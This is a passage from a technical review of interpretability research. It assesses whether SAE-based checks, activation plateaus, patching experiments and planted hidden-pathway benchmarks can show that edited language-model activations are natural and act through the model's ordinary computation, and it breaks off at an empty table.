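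The paper's headline comparison, between SAE steering and a light form of fine-tuning called LoRA, uses different concepts for each method. SAE steering scored close to LoRA, but its score comes from these tags, while LoRA's comes from the concepts in *AxBench*. Prompting also scored higher on the new tags than on the Neuronpedia descriptions, which suggests that the tags are easier for every method. It is better to compare SAE steering with prompting on the same tags. SAE steering nearly matched prompting on whether the text contained the concept, but prompting still had a higher combined score.

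*Does Steering Break Your Model?* uses the same 500 concepts from *AxBench*, so its choice of concepts depends on an SAE, but it measures side effects without one, mostly with outside benchmarks. It also includes a control vector, made by shuffling the positive and negative examples before taking the difference in means.

### Controls that break the circle

The simplest control is a measure that does not use an SAE. In the worked example, nearest-neighbour distance is enough, because the edited activation is 7.1 from the reference set, while natural activations of the same kind are at most 2 apart. KL divergence and benchmarks are also independent of the dictionary, but they test the model's output, not whether the activation is typical. The researcher should choose the measure before tuning the edit, because a measure used to select the edit's strength is no longer an independent check.

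Another SAE can help check the edit if its latents divide the space differently. Suppose a second training run on the same five-dimensional data gives one latent to each pair, along (1, 1, 0, 0, 0)/√2 and (0, 0, 1, 1, 0)/√2. With this SAE, natural activations have an L0 of 1 and still have an error of 1. The edited activation (5, 0, 5, 0, 1) makes both latents fire at about 3.5, and the SAE reconstructs it as (2.5, 2.5, 2.5, 2.5, 0). The error is √26 ≈ 5.1, about five times the natural value, so the edit fails this check even though it passed with the first SAE.

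This is harder in practice than in the example. The example has only two natural pairs, so the sparsity penalty favours the second dictionary, but concepts in real text occur in far too many combinations for each combination to have its own latent. If the second run learns the same four latents as the first, the edit passes again, so the second run needs at least a different random seed. Delisle and Tan found that most of the important latents in GPT-2 had no match in another run, which suggests that even a new seed can change a dictionary considerably. A different architecture, width or training set makes the second SAE more likely to fail in different places from the first.

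A researcher can test whether a check catches bad edits by running it on edits known to be bad. One way to make such an edit is to combine half of the active latents from one prompt with half from an unrelated prompt, decode the mixture, and add back the original reconstruction error. The mixture has about as many active latents as natural data, but in a combination that text is unlikely to produce. Another way is to multiply a natural activation's latents by ten. If these edits pass the check based on SAE scores, then passing it doesn't show that the real edit is in distribution.

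Natural activations are the positive controls. They should come from text that was not used to train the SAE or for tuning, and some of that text should express the target concept. If natural activations often fail the check, a failure by the edited activation is weak evidence against the edit, because the SAE may be poor at that kind of text.

The pass rates of the two sets of controls determine how much evidence a pass provides. Suppose 95% of natural activations and 90% of known-bad edits pass a check. A pass then multiplies the odds that an activation is natural by only 0.95/0.90, or about 1.06. A failure doubles the odds that it is bad, because 10% of bad edits fail, compared with 5% of natural activations. If only 5% of the bad edits passed, a pass would multiply the odds that the activation is natural by 19. These figures apply only to edits that resemble the controls, so the bad edits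 should come from the same SAE and the same procedure as the edit under test.

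## Whether activations that suit an autoencoder behave like natural ones

If a good SAE score meant that an activation was natural, the model's later layers would respond to it as they do to natural activations. Researchers can test this by passing the activation to those layers and measuring the response. The first such experiments, in 2024, used GPT-2 Small. Researchers have since studied larger models and what a good score implies about the SAE itself.

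### Reconstruction errors and random errors

The simplest activation that suits an SAE is its own reconstruction of a natural one. Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, re-examined an experiment from March of that year, in which reconstructions disturbed the model more than the size of their errors would suggest. For each natural activation x with reconstruction x̂, the experiment compared two edits:

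- replacing x with x̂, an error of length ε = ‖x − x̂‖;
- replacing x with x + εu, where u is a random direction of length one.

Over 2 million tokens, SAE reconstructions changed the predictions 2.2 to 4.5 times as much as random errors of equal length, depending on the layer, as measured by KL divergence. The ratio stayed above two when the edit affected only one token, so errors building up across tokens did not explain the difference. Neither did the tendency of SAEs to make reconstructions too short. For SAEs trained on the output of attention layers, the ratio was only 0.9 to 1.7.

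Researchers proposed three main explanations:

- *Missing concepts.* An SAE may leave out a concept altogether, while a random error only blurs it.
- *Concentrated errors.* A random error changes everything that the later layers read by a little, and they may ignore small changes. An SAE's error may change a few things by a lot.
- *A weak baseline.* Natural activations vary much more in some directions than in others, but the random errors were equally likely to point anywhere.

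Lee and Heimersheim tested the third explanation with more realistic random directions. For the direction of the error, they used the difference between two points drawn from a Gaussian with the mean and covariance of natural activations, or between two natural activations from unrelated texts. With either baseline, the average KL was generally much closer to that of the reconstructions, and at layer 6 it was nearly the same. The match varied a lot between layers, so the choice of baseline may not explain the whole gap.

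A weak baseline could produce a gap of this size. Suppose, for simplicity, that the predictions depend equally on 10% of the directions and not on the rest, and that half the squared length of a typical difference between natural activations lies in those directions. A uniformly random error has only 10% of its squared length there. For small edits, KL grows in proportion to that share, so an error that resembles a natural difference has five times the KL of a uniformly random one of the same length. The SAE's errors could then look unusually harmful only because they resemble ordinary variation.

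This reply removes a reason to think that SAE errors are peculiar, but it doesn't show that reconstructions are natural. The realistic random errors also produce activations that no text would produce, so the result shows only that reconstructions are comparable to other unnatural edits of the same length.

A low KL would not establish whether activations that suit an autoencoder behave like natural ones either. Lee and Heimersheim also studied end-to-end SAEs, which are trained to produce reconstructions that leave the model's predictions unchanged. These SAEs generally have large reconstruction errors but low KL. When Lee and Heimersheim lengthened the errors, KL stayed low up to a length of about 50 and then rose steeply. For comparison, two natural activations at that layer are about 82 apart on average.

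### Activation plateaus

Another test measures how far an activation can move before the model's predictions change. In *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*, Heimersheim and Mendel (2024) took the activation at the last token of a ten-token text, early in GPT-2 Small, and rotated it in a random direction without changing its length. The predictions barely changed until the rotation reached about 40 degrees. They call this flat region an activation plateau. When they started from a random point with realistic mean and covariance, the predictions began to change immediately.

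Heimersheim and Mendel propose that error correction explains these plateaus. A model may represent more concepts than it has dimensions, which is called superposition. The directions for different concepts then overlap, so activating one concept slightly activates others. A model that ignored these small activations would also ignore small random edits. Heimersheim and Mendel warn that the explanation may be more trivial, such as GPT-2 behaving strangely on unfamiliar activations. A test of naturalness could work under either explanation, as long as plateaus reliably separate natural activations from unnatural ones.

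Plateaus seem to come from training. *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* (2024) reports that trained models have regions within which moving an activation hardly changes the output, while randomly initialised models do not. The boundaries of these regions sharpen as training progresses and as models get larger.

Heimersheim and Mendel also found that moving an activation towards another natural activation changed the output sooner than moving it towards a random point. This second result is weaker because both directions subtract the original activation from the target, so moving along either one partly erases the original. Lee and Heimersheim found that directions that include this subtraction change the output more. When they used directions without it, natural and covariance-matched random directions had almost the same effect. Heimersheim has since said that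 the subtraction may largely explain the earlier difference.

### Activations assembled from latents

The most direct test of SAE-friendly activations uses combinations of latents that did not come from any text. Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*, encoded a natural activation and replaced its active latents with others while keeping their values. They then decoded the result. They chose the new latents in three ways:

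- at random;
- from the ten latents that fire about as often as the one being replaced;
- by geometry, so that each new latent had the same cosine similarity to the new strongest latent as the old one had to the old strongest latent. They also matched the strongest latent for how often it fires.

All three recipes aim to keep the number of active latents and their values the same as in a natural activation.

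#### Moving towards a synthetic activation

Giglemiani and colleagues pushed natural activations at layer 1 towards different targets in 100 equal steps, and recorded the step at which the activations after the final layer changed fastest. Averaged over 1,000 pushes per target, the fastest change came at step 41 for natural targets and step 52 for random points with realistic covariance.

They compared the distributions of these steps using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) statistic, which is the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they do not overlap. The table gives the KS distance from the results for natural targets. In the last column, each push reaches its target in 100 steps, however far away the target is.

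| Target | KS, fixed steps | KS, relative steps |
|---|---|---|
| Random point with realistic covariance | 0.45 | 0.62 |
| Random latents | 0.39 | 0.19 |
| Latents matched for frequency | 0.28 | 0.27 |
| Latents matched for geometry | 0.11 | 0.22 |

The fixed-step value for random latents comes from a second run, in which the other fixed-step values changed by at most 0.03.

With fixed steps, matching the geometry brings synthetic activations close to natural ones. Giglemiani and colleagues conclude that a natural activation is more than a "bag of SAE latents". But the geometry-matched targets were also nearer to the starting points than the frequency-matched ones, and a push reaches a nearer target sooner. With relative steps, most of the advantage disappears. Giglemiani and colleagues write that random latents do worst of the three recipes in this version, but in their table random latents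 have the lowest KS. So the evidence that geometry matters is weaker than it looks from the headline figures of 0.11 and 0.28.

The experiment also pushes each original activation directly towards a target, which is the kind of direction that Lee and Heimersheim criticised. Erasing the original activation may therefore cause part of the difference between natural and random targets.

#### Plateaus around a synthetic activation

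The plateau experiment avoids these problems because every push is towards a random point and only the starting point differs. Giglemiani and colleagues counted the steps until the final activations had moved a distance of 20. Natural activations had the flattest plateaus. Geometry-matched activations had plateaus about as flat as those of random starting points, and frequency-matched activations had less flat ones.

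An activation can therefore have a realistic number of latents, with realistic values and geometry, and still lack the plateau that natural activations have. The later layers of a real model respond differently to these combinations of latents than to natural activations, which supports the worry about circular checks.

The missing plateaus are mainly due to the combination of latents, not to reconstruction error. Giglemiani and colleagues found that reconstructions of natural activations have plateaus. As targets, these reconstructions were also almost indistinguishable from the originals, with a KS statistic of 0.02 for fixed steps and 0.11 for relative steps.

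Giglemiani and colleagues tested one early layer of one small model, and their recipes for synthetic activations did not control for which latents tend to fire together. Synthetic activations that respected co-occurrence might have better plateaus. Measuring distances between activations was sensible, because they found that KL produces a plateau-like curve even for edits just before the output, where no layers remain to correct anything.

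### Later tests on larger models

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, found plateaus in six newer models with 1.7 to 9 billion parameters. They also tested whether the models are especially sensitive to particular directions. They rotated activations at an early layer towards one direction, another, and mixtures of the two, and recorded the angle α at which the response crossed a threshold.

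If only the overall size of an edit matters, then after adjusting for how sensitive the model is to each direction, the threshold angles for the mixtures trace an ellipse. If the model responds specially to the two original directions, an even mixture has to go further. For two directions that reach the threshold at the same angle, their formula gives

sin α_mixture = 2^(1/2 − 1/p) · sin α_single

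Here p is 2 if neither direction is special and above 2 if both are. It was about 2.3 for difference-in-means directions, such as those for gender and wealth, and about 2 for random directions and principal components. For SAE decoder directions, p was above 2 but lower than for difference-in-means directions.

The effect is small, since with p = 2.3 an even mixture has to go only about 5% further than a single direction. The SAE result comes from one model, Gemma-2-9B, and the 33 most active latents at layer 2. Still, it is evidence that SAE directions have some special status for the model, which earlier comparisons had left in doubt. In GPT-2, Lee and Heimersheim found that SAE directions had more effect than realistic random ones for some SAEs and less for others.

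Special directions do not guarantee natural combinations, so a test of whole activations is more relevant here. *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins* supplies one that requires no SAE. It computes how much an activation x grows as it passes through one or more layers f:

growth = ‖f(x)‖ / ‖x‖

Natural activations usually grow moderately, while many synthetic ones shrink. The paper compares natural activations with random Gaussian points that have a realistic mean and covariance, and with "shuffled" points, which take each coordinate from a different natural activation. At each model's best layer, a natural activation grew more than a Gaussian one 96.5% of the time in Qwen, 98.3% in Llama and 99.7% in OLMo.

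This check is promising because Gaussian points with the right covariance pass the Mahalanobis test by design. It is also relevant to real edits, because shuffled points are an extreme form of partial patch. The difference fades as synthetic activations go through more layers, so researchers should measure growth soon after the edit.

The same paper complicates the use of plateaus. Natural activations could be told apart from synthetic ones by the path between two of them, but not by how strongly the layers stretch the space right at a single activation. The layers usually stretch a region between two natural activations, while two synthetic ones tend to share a single basin. Testing a small neighbourhood may therefore miss a difference that a longer path would reveal.

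### Reconstructions of Llama activations

SAE reconstructions in larger models also differ measurably from natural activations. Luo and colleagues found a Fréchet distance of 1.99 for reconstructions on a smaller Llama model, where the lower bound was 0.22, and 6.91 on a larger one, where the lower bound was 2.60.

For comparison, samples from Luo and colleagues' generative model, which produces activations from pure noise, had distances of 0.53 on the smaller Llama and 5.93 on the larger one. On the smaller model, the samples were much closer to natural activations than the reconstructions were. They were only modestly closer on the larger model, at 3.33 above the lower bound compared with 4.31 for the reconstructions.

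The SAE reconstructions had an easier task than the generative model's samples because each started from a natural activation, but their higher Fréchet distances are unsurprising. An SAE that leaves out part of the variance reduces the overall spread of the activations, which raises the Fréchet distance even if no individual reconstruction is strange. The generative model's samples don't correspond to any particular prompt, so they can match the natural distribution and still be useless as replacements at a given token.

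Luo and colleagues tested replacements separately, by measuring how much they raised the larger Llama model's loss on 2,048 held-out sequences compared with an unedited run. For the generative model, they mixed each natural activation with noise in equal parts and had that model remove the noise.

| Replacement | Rise in loss, base model | Rise in loss, instruction-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| SAE reconstruction | 0.198 | 0.222 |
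| Generative model | 0.051 | 0.086 |

On the base model, these figures correspond to a rise in perplexity of about 22% for the SAE and 5% for the generative model. Luo and colleagues suggest that SAE reconstructions are further off-manifold because the SAE gives up some accuracy for sparsity. That is plausible, but the SAE may also have made larger errors. They used a fixed amount of noise rather than matching the lengths of the two errors, as the GPT-2 experiments did. Matching the lengths would better test whether the *direction* of the SAE's error is unusually harmful.

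### Whether good scores show that an SAE found the right features

An SAE would be a more trustworthy test of activations if its latents matched the features the model uses. Three studies show that low reconstruction error and readable latents are weaker evidence of such a match than researchers have often assumed.

#### SAEs with frozen random parts

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) first tested SAEs on artificial data with known features. Each data point was a vector of 100 numbers, made by adding about 20 of 3,200 random directions. In a version where some features were much more common than others, four types of SAE each explained about 71% of the variance, but three of them recovered only 7–9% of the true directions, mainly the most common ones. The fourth type, TopK, recovered 43%.

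They then trained SAEs on Gemma-2-2B while preventing parts of them from learning. The table shows results for one type of SAE with an average of 160 active latents. Probing accuracy is how well a single latent identifies a concept. The editing score measures whether changing latents alters one fact, such as a city's country, without altering other facts.

| Version | Explained variance | Probing accuracy | Editing score |
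|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Decoder held near its random start | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Decoder frozen at random | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Encoder frozen at random | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Korznikov and colleagues conclude that these metrics cannot be used to establish that an SAE has learned meaningful features. The strongest evidence is that an SAE whose decoder was kept near its random starting values nearly matches the full SAE. The two also scored similarly on how well a language model could describe their latents, at 0.88 and 0.90 respectively.

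The decoder in this version can still learn a good deal, because each direction only had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. A direction can therefore turn by up to 37 degrees, enough to reach a cosine of about 0.6 with almost any chosen feature. In a space of 2,304 dimensions, even the closest of the SAE's 73,728 initial random directions would typically have a cosine of only about 0.1 with that feature.

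The fully frozen versions are a cleaner test, and the trained SAE explains clearly more variance than they do. Across several models, layers and types of SAE, it explained significantly more variance than the restricted versions in all 30 comparisons. It was significantly better at probing in 21 of the 30 and at editing in 20. An SAE evidently learns something about natural activations from training, even if the usual scores cannot show that it has found the model's features.

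#### SAEs trained on random models

A stricter test compares SAE scores on trained and untrained language models. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies with random weights. In many settings, especially with the larger models, the two sets of SAEs had similar reconstruction scores and their latents were equally easy to describe.

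As a control, Heap and colleagues fed the trained models fresh random noise in place of each token's usual vector. SAEs trained on the resulting activations generally reconstructed them much worse, and descriptions of their latents were barely better than chance. The scores therefore depend on structure in the data, but a random model can preserve enough of the text's structure to score well.

One measure, the range of tokens a latent fired on, did separate trained models from random ones. Latents in the random models tended to fire on one or a few tokens, while those in later layers of the trained models fired on a wider range, as one would expect if they represented more abstract concepts.

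*Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* finds that randomly initialised transformers lack stable regions. In a separate study, SAEs fit the activations of randomly initialised transformers about as well as those of trained models. Together, these results are evidence against the idea that a good SAE fit reflects how a model computes. The two studies used different model families, so measuring both properties in the same models would make the comparison more reliable.

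#### An audit of the benchmarks

Better benchmarks could in principle identify the SAEs that have found the right features. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) audited six evaluations in SAEBench, the standard test suite. Chanin repeated each evaluation on the same SAE, tracked how its score changed during training, and checked three of the six against artificial data with known features.

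Two of the evaluations, which test whether removing selected latents affects one concept without affecting others, failed badly. At some settings, their scores fell as the SAE trained. On artificial data, one of the two ranked a perfect SAE, built from the true features, below 11 of 35 trained ones. The most reliable evaluation trains simple classifiers on a few latents across 113 datasets, but even it distinguished poorly between similar SAEs.

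Plain reconstruction error distinguished SAEs more clearly and consistently than any of the evaluations did. This means the error is stable enough to be useful as a measurement, but it doesn't measure how many correct features an SAE recovers. In the artificial data of Korznikov and colleagues, SAEs with nearly the same explained variance recovered between 7% and 43% of the correct features.

### Detecting unnatural activations without the right features

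An SAE can have the wrong features and still detect some unnatural activations. Suppose natural activations are non-negative combinations of two features, (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0). An SAE learns the directions (1, 1, 0), (1, −1, 0) and (−1, 1, 0), each scaled to length one. None matches a true feature, but together they reconstruct every natural activation exactly. If an edit pushes an activation by 3 along the third axis, the SAE cannot represent the change, and the reconstruction error rises from 0 to 3.

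An SAE with the wrong features can miss unnatural activations. The point (2, −1, 0) contains a negative amount of the second feature, which never happens naturally, but the SAE reconstructs it perfectly from two latents. An SAE with the true features would have an error of 1. So the sanity checks do not refute the use of reconstruction error to detect unnatural activations, but they weaken the case for treating a low error as strong evidence that an activation is natural.

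They cast more doubt on claims about individual latents. If an SAE's latents need not be the model's features, a normal L0 shows only that the activation is simple in the SAE's terms. Likewise, the claim that an edit "changed only the honesty latent" depends on that latent meaning what its label suggests, and a good describability score is not enough to show that it does.

A frozen SAE would also be a useful control for detecting edited activations. The version with random decoder directions explained 57% of the variance when those directions had the covariance of natural activations, and 43% when they were uniformly random. Some of an SAE's ability to reconstruct activations therefore comes from the overall shape of their distribution, which a Gaussian with the same covariance shares. If a frozen SAE separates edited from natural activations as well as a trained one does, the trained SAE's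 features add nothing to the test.

A researcher testing an SAE-based check could add covariance-matched Gaussian points and the synthetic combinations of Giglemiani and colleagues to the known-bad edits. The SAE has a good chance of catching the Gaussian points, because they lack the sparse structure it learned to exploit. It is most likely to miss combinations of its own latents, so a researcher who builds edits from latents should also check them with growth or plateaus.

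## Whether the edit works through the model's ordinary computation

An edit can produce the expected answer through computation that the model never uses on ordinary text. Examining the edited activation and the output is not enough to tell whether this happened. Growth and activation plateaus show how later layers respond to an activation, but not whether a particular answer depended on something unusual in that response. Supporting a claim about the model's own mechanism therefore requires testing the computation between the edit and the answer.

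### Harmless and pernicious divergence

Grant and colleagues distinguish harmless from pernicious divergence between edited and natural activations. Divergence is harmless if it lies in directions that don't affect the later computation. It is pernicious if it activates a hidden pathway, which is a unit, direction or subcircuit that is inactive on natural inputs but influences behaviour after the edit.

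They define the ignored directions as the behavioural null-space:

N(ψ, X) = {v : ψ(x + v) = ψ(x) for every x in X}

Here X is a set of activations and ψ is the computation of interest, usually all the layers after the edit. If ψ is a single weight matrix W, every vector v with Wv = 0 qualifies, because W(x + v) = Wx.

Some shifts outside the null-space are also harmless. Suppose the later layers use only the sign of a value. Lowering the value by 3 leaves its sign unchanged if it starts at 4, but flips the sign if it starts at 0.5. The shift is therefore outside the null-space of any set X that contains both activations, even though it is harmless for the one that starts at 4.

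Whether a divergence is harmful also depends on the claim being made. A vector in the null-space of all the later layers cannot change their output, but it can change individual neurons whose effects cancel, which matters for claims about those neurons. A hidden pathway undermines the claim that the model ordinarily uses a vector to track gender, but not the claim that the vector is enough to make the model say "she".

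#### A hidden pathway in a small network

Grant and colleagues build a network that takes four numbers as input, passes them through three units and adds up the units' outputs. If the total is positive, the network assigns the input to class A.

- Unit 1: ReLU(0.75h₁ + 0.25h₂ + 0.5h₄ − 0.5)
- Unit 2: ReLU(h₂ − 0.5)
- Unit 3: ReLU(h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄)

Each class has two natural activations. The edit adds the difference in means between the classes, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), to the class B activations.

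| Activation | Units 1, 2, 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Natural A: (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25, 0, 0 | 0.25 |
| Natural A: (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0, 0.5, 0 | 0.5 |
| Natural B: (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
| Natural B: (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
| First B after the edit: (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0, 0, 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Second B after the edit: (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25, 0, 0 | 0.25 |

Both edits change the answer to A. The first changes it only through unit 3, which is inactive on every natural activation. The second produces the same unit values as a natural member of class A, even though the edited activation is not natural.

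Grant and colleagues suggest projecting the edited activation onto the weighted averages of natural class A activations. This removes the effect, which they take as confirmation that divergence caused it. But both edits project to the same point, (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), where the total is zero, so the projection also removes the effect of the second edit, which worked through an ordinary unit. This test can reject a harmless edit because an average of natural activations may not behave like any of them.

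Hidden pathways can also cause behavioural changes that appear only in some contexts. Grant and colleagues call these dormant behavioural changes. They add a third class and a context signal to the network. After the first edit, a signal between 0.75 and 1 switches the answer to the third class, a switch that never happens on natural inputs. An experiment that used only weaker signals would miss this change.

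When "harmless" simply means "in the null-space", a researcher can test an edit by isolating the part of the edited activation that lies off the local surface of natural activations, adding it to a range of other natural activations, and checking whether any output changes. The test's proposers acknowledge that it is only approximate, and that they have no principled way to classify harmful divergence for every claim.

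### The dispute over subspace patching

An earlier dispute concerned whether hidden pathways cause misleading results in real models. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, studied patches that copy only an activation's component along one direction v, of length one:

h′ = h_t + ((h_s − h_t)·v) v

Patching along a direction v changes the answer only if the activation's component along v differs between the two prompts and affects the output. Makelov and colleagues show that v can combine two unrelated directions that each have only one of these properties. The component along the "disconnected" direction differs between the prompts but has no effect on later layers. The other direction is called "dormant" because changing the component along it could change the output, but that component is the same on both prompts.

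In their example, a network turns a number x into three hidden values, (h₁, h₂, h₃) = (x, 0, x), and outputs 2h₂ + h₃, which equals x. h₁ is disconnected, since it doesn't affect the output, and h₂ is dormant, since it is always 0. Patching from a source with x = 5 into a target with x = 1 along the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 changes the target's hidden values from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), because the difference in h₁ also changes h₂. The output becomes 2·2 + 1 = 5, the same as if the patch had copied h₃ from the source, although h₃ has not changed.

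#### Evidence from GPT-2 Small

Makelov and colleagues looked for this effect in sentences that mention two people, such as Mary and John, and then repeat one of the names. If the sentence ends "John gave a bottle of milk to", GPT-2 Small completes it with "Mary". Earlier work had found that attention heads in layers 7 and 8 signal which name's position to ignore, while the MLP in layer 8 contributes little. Makelov and colleagues used distributed alignment search (DAS) to learn two directions for this signal, one inside that MLP and one in the residual stream after it.

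The table shows how much each patch reduced the model's preference for the right name over the wrong one, measured by the logit difference. At 100%, the preference is gone. The last column shows the reduction after removing the part of the direction that has no effect on the next computation. The next computation is the MLP's own output matrix for the MLP patch, and the three attention heads that copy the name for the residual stream patch.

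| Location | Whole activation | Learned direction | Without the ignored part |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP, layer 8 | −8% | 46.7% | 13.5% |
| Residual stream | 123.6% | 140.7% | 127.5% |

In the MLP, copying the full activation slightly strengthened the model's preference for the right answer, while copying one direction removed nearly half of that preference. Most of the second effect depended on a component that the MLP's output matrix maps to zero. In the residual stream, all three patches worked. The test sentences used names and templates that were not in DAS's training data, so overfitting to particular sentences does not explain the result.

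Makelov and colleagues expect such directions in most MLPs that sit between two components communicating through the residual stream. The hidden layer of a GPT-2 Small MLP has 3,072 dimensions and its output has 768, so at least 2,304 independent directions in the hidden layer have no effect on the output. Activations along some of these will usually differ between the prompts, and some other direction will usually be able to write the signal. They found a direction with a strong effect even after replacing the MLP's weights with random ones.

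#### The reply

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) accept that this geometry is common but reject the word "illusion". They argue that nothing prevents natural activations from varying along directions that have no effect on later layers, so even a faithful direction can have a component with no effect.

Wu and colleagues argue that removing this part would also disqualify h₃ in the three-value example. What remains of (0, 0, 1) is (0, 0.4, 0.2), and patching with that vector moves the output from 1 to only 1.8. However, the patch formula requires a vector of length one, and this one has length about 0.45. Patching with the rescaled vector gives (1, 1.6, 1.8) and an output of 5 again, although Wu and colleagues expect rescaling to make the problem worse. So h₃ passes the test, but so does the misleading direction,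 because removing its ignored part leaves the same vector. The example therefore shows that the test can miss an illusion, not that it rejects faithful directions.

Their objections to the evidence from real models are stronger. The MLP direction changed the predicted name in only 4.2% of cases, compared with 74.8% for the residual-stream direction. A fall in the logit difference can look large even when the probabilities barely change. If the probability of the right name goes from 0.505 to 0.5025, half of the preference disappears. In a further experiment on factual recall, Makelov and colleagues learned each direction from a single pair of facts, which makes overfitting likely.

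Makelov and colleagues argued that several components often share a task, so one that reliably removes half of the preference matters even if it rarely changes the answer on its own. This is reasonable, but it does not show that the MLP normally has this effect. The MLP's whole-activation result of −8% suggests that it does not, unless the MLP contains two signals that normally cancel. Makelov and colleagues consider such cancellation less likely, partly because of the result with random weights.

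The two sides came closer to agreeing. Atticus Geiger co-wrote both the reply and the conference version of the original paper (Makelov, Lange and colleagues, 2024), which adds that the effect seems strongest when the search overfits a small dataset.

#### Safeguards that followed

A useful check is to compare the effect of patching a learned direction with that of patching the whole activation, and *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) develops this further. A larger effect from the direction is a warning sign but not proof of an illusion, since the residual-stream direction in the table also had a larger effect than the whole activation. *Whose Effect Is It?* also points out that a one-direction patch never changes an activation by more than the full difference between two natural activations. An edit can therefore activate a hidden pathway without being unusually large.

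Makelov and colleagues recommend patching the residual stream, because everything that earlier layers computed at that position has to pass through it. *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025) cites this advice to defend its own patches. Patching there avoids the problem of editing an MLP that the signal normally bypasses, but later layers may still have units that only an unnatural residual stream would activate.

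### Planted pathways as ground truth

The dispute was hard to settle because nobody knew which successful edits in a real model had bypassed its ordinary computation. Liu and Chen solved this by adding hidden pathways to pretrained models. They tested 928 configurations and about 1.4 million edits to the residual stream across GPT-2 small, Pythia-1.4B, Pythia-6.9B and Qwen2.5-7B.

The models chose between two answers. In the agreement task, "The keys near the cabinet" calls for "are" rather than "is". In the gender task, "The king from Paris said that" calls for "he" rather than "she". An edit succeeds if it makes the model give the answer that the source prompt calls for.

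Each planted unit reads the input to a later MLP, x̃, along a direction u:

a = ReLU(u·x̃ − b)

The threshold b is slightly above the highest value of u·x̃ on any benchmark prompt. The unit is therefore silent on all of these prompts and leaves the model's answers unchanged, but an edit can push x̃ past the threshold. Each configuration has 24 such units, half of which favour one of the two answers. There are four kinds of pathway:

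- *Silent*: new units write directly to the output.
- *Hijack*: the units drive one existing neuron.
- *Distributed*: they drive 64 existing neurons.
- *In-range*: they drive 128 existing neurons, but each stays within its natural range, so only the combination is unnatural.

Liu and Chen test whether an edit used a pathway by repeating the edit with the planted units switched off. Suppose the logit difference in favour of the intended answer is 2 with the pathway on. If it is −1 with the pathway off, the edit was a wrong-mechanism success. If it is 1.5, the edit would have succeeded without the pathway.

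#### Distances among successful edits

Liu and Chen score each detector by AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong-mechanism success gets a higher score than a randomly chosen genuine one. A perfect detector has an AUROC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5. For example, if two wrong-mechanism successes score 3 and 1 and two genuine ones score 2 and 4, the wrong-mechanism success has the higher score in one of the four possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.25.

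On the gender task, nearest-neighbour and local-PCA distances had AUROCs of 0.21 to 0.46 across all models and kinds of pathway, so wrong-mechanism successes tended to lie closer to natural activations than genuine successes did. Liu and Chen suggest that a small intervention can change the decision through a pathway, while changing it through the model's own mechanism often takes a larger one.

Reversing the score would not give a reliable detector, because the relationship changes between tasks and models. On the agreement task, the distances scored 0.20 to 0.47 in GPT-2 and Qwen but 0.47 to 0.62 in the Pythia models. Over both tasks, scores ranged from 0.28 to 0.82 for Mahalanobis distance and from 0.23 to 0.87 for the practical test by Grant and colleagues.

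Distances were more useful when Liu and Chen included unsuccessful edits and tried to identify the edits whose decision was mostly due to a pathway. Local-PCA distance scored 0.53 to 0.84 on this test. A distance check can therefore help find edits that disturb the later layers, but it is little help in telling apart the successful edits that a researcher would report as evidence.

#### Searches that find the shortcut

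Methods that optimise an edit for the intended answer often found the planted pathways. When Liu and Chen trained DAS on the gender task with silent, hijack or distributed pathways present, 81% to 100% of its successes depended mainly on those pathways. On the agreement task, the share was at most 7% in GPT-2 but reached 76% in Qwen. High accuracy from a learned edit is therefore weak evidence about the model's mechanism if an easier pathway may exist.

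In GPT-2, penalising DAS for unnatural activity in later layers largely prevented this. On the gender task, the share of successes that depended on these pathways fell from at least 98.5% to under 5%, while the success rate fell only from 94–98% to 87–89%. The penalty did not solve the problem when the search was restricted so that it could not use the genuine signal. That search succeeded less often, but at least 92% of its remaining successes still depended on these pathways.

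### Hidden-Pathway Contribution

Liu and Chen also propose a detector, Hidden-Pathway Contribution (HPC), that needs no planted pathways or labels. In its main version, the researcher:

1. runs the unedited model on natural prompts and records, for each answer, the range of every later MLP neuron at the final token, from the 0.1th to the 99.9th percentile;
2. runs the edited model and notes its answer and logit difference, LD;
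3. repeats the edited run while clamping every later neuron to its range for that answer, layer by layer, so that each layer receives input from already clamped ones;
4. measures how much of the decision has disappeared.

With LD_c as the logit difference in the clamped run, the score is

HPC = max(0, sign(LD)(LD − LD_c)) / median |LD on natural prompts|

If the edit gives a logit difference of 3 and clamping lowers it to −1, the drop is 4. Dividing that by a typical natural difference of 4 gives an HPC of 1. If every neuron was already in range, clamping changes nothing and HPC is 0.

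The same procedure distinguishes the two edits in the small network above. Unit 3 is always zero for natural members of class A, so clamping it removes the first edit's entire effect. The second edit keeps its effect because all its unit values are in range.

The table gives AUROCs among successful edits. "Visible" pathways are the silent, hijack and distributed kinds, which push single units outside their natural range. The last column uses a variant of HPC that first projects each later MLP's activations onto the local surface of natural activations with the same answer.

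| Model and task | Local PCA, visible | HPC, visible | HPC, in-range | HPC with projection, in-range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
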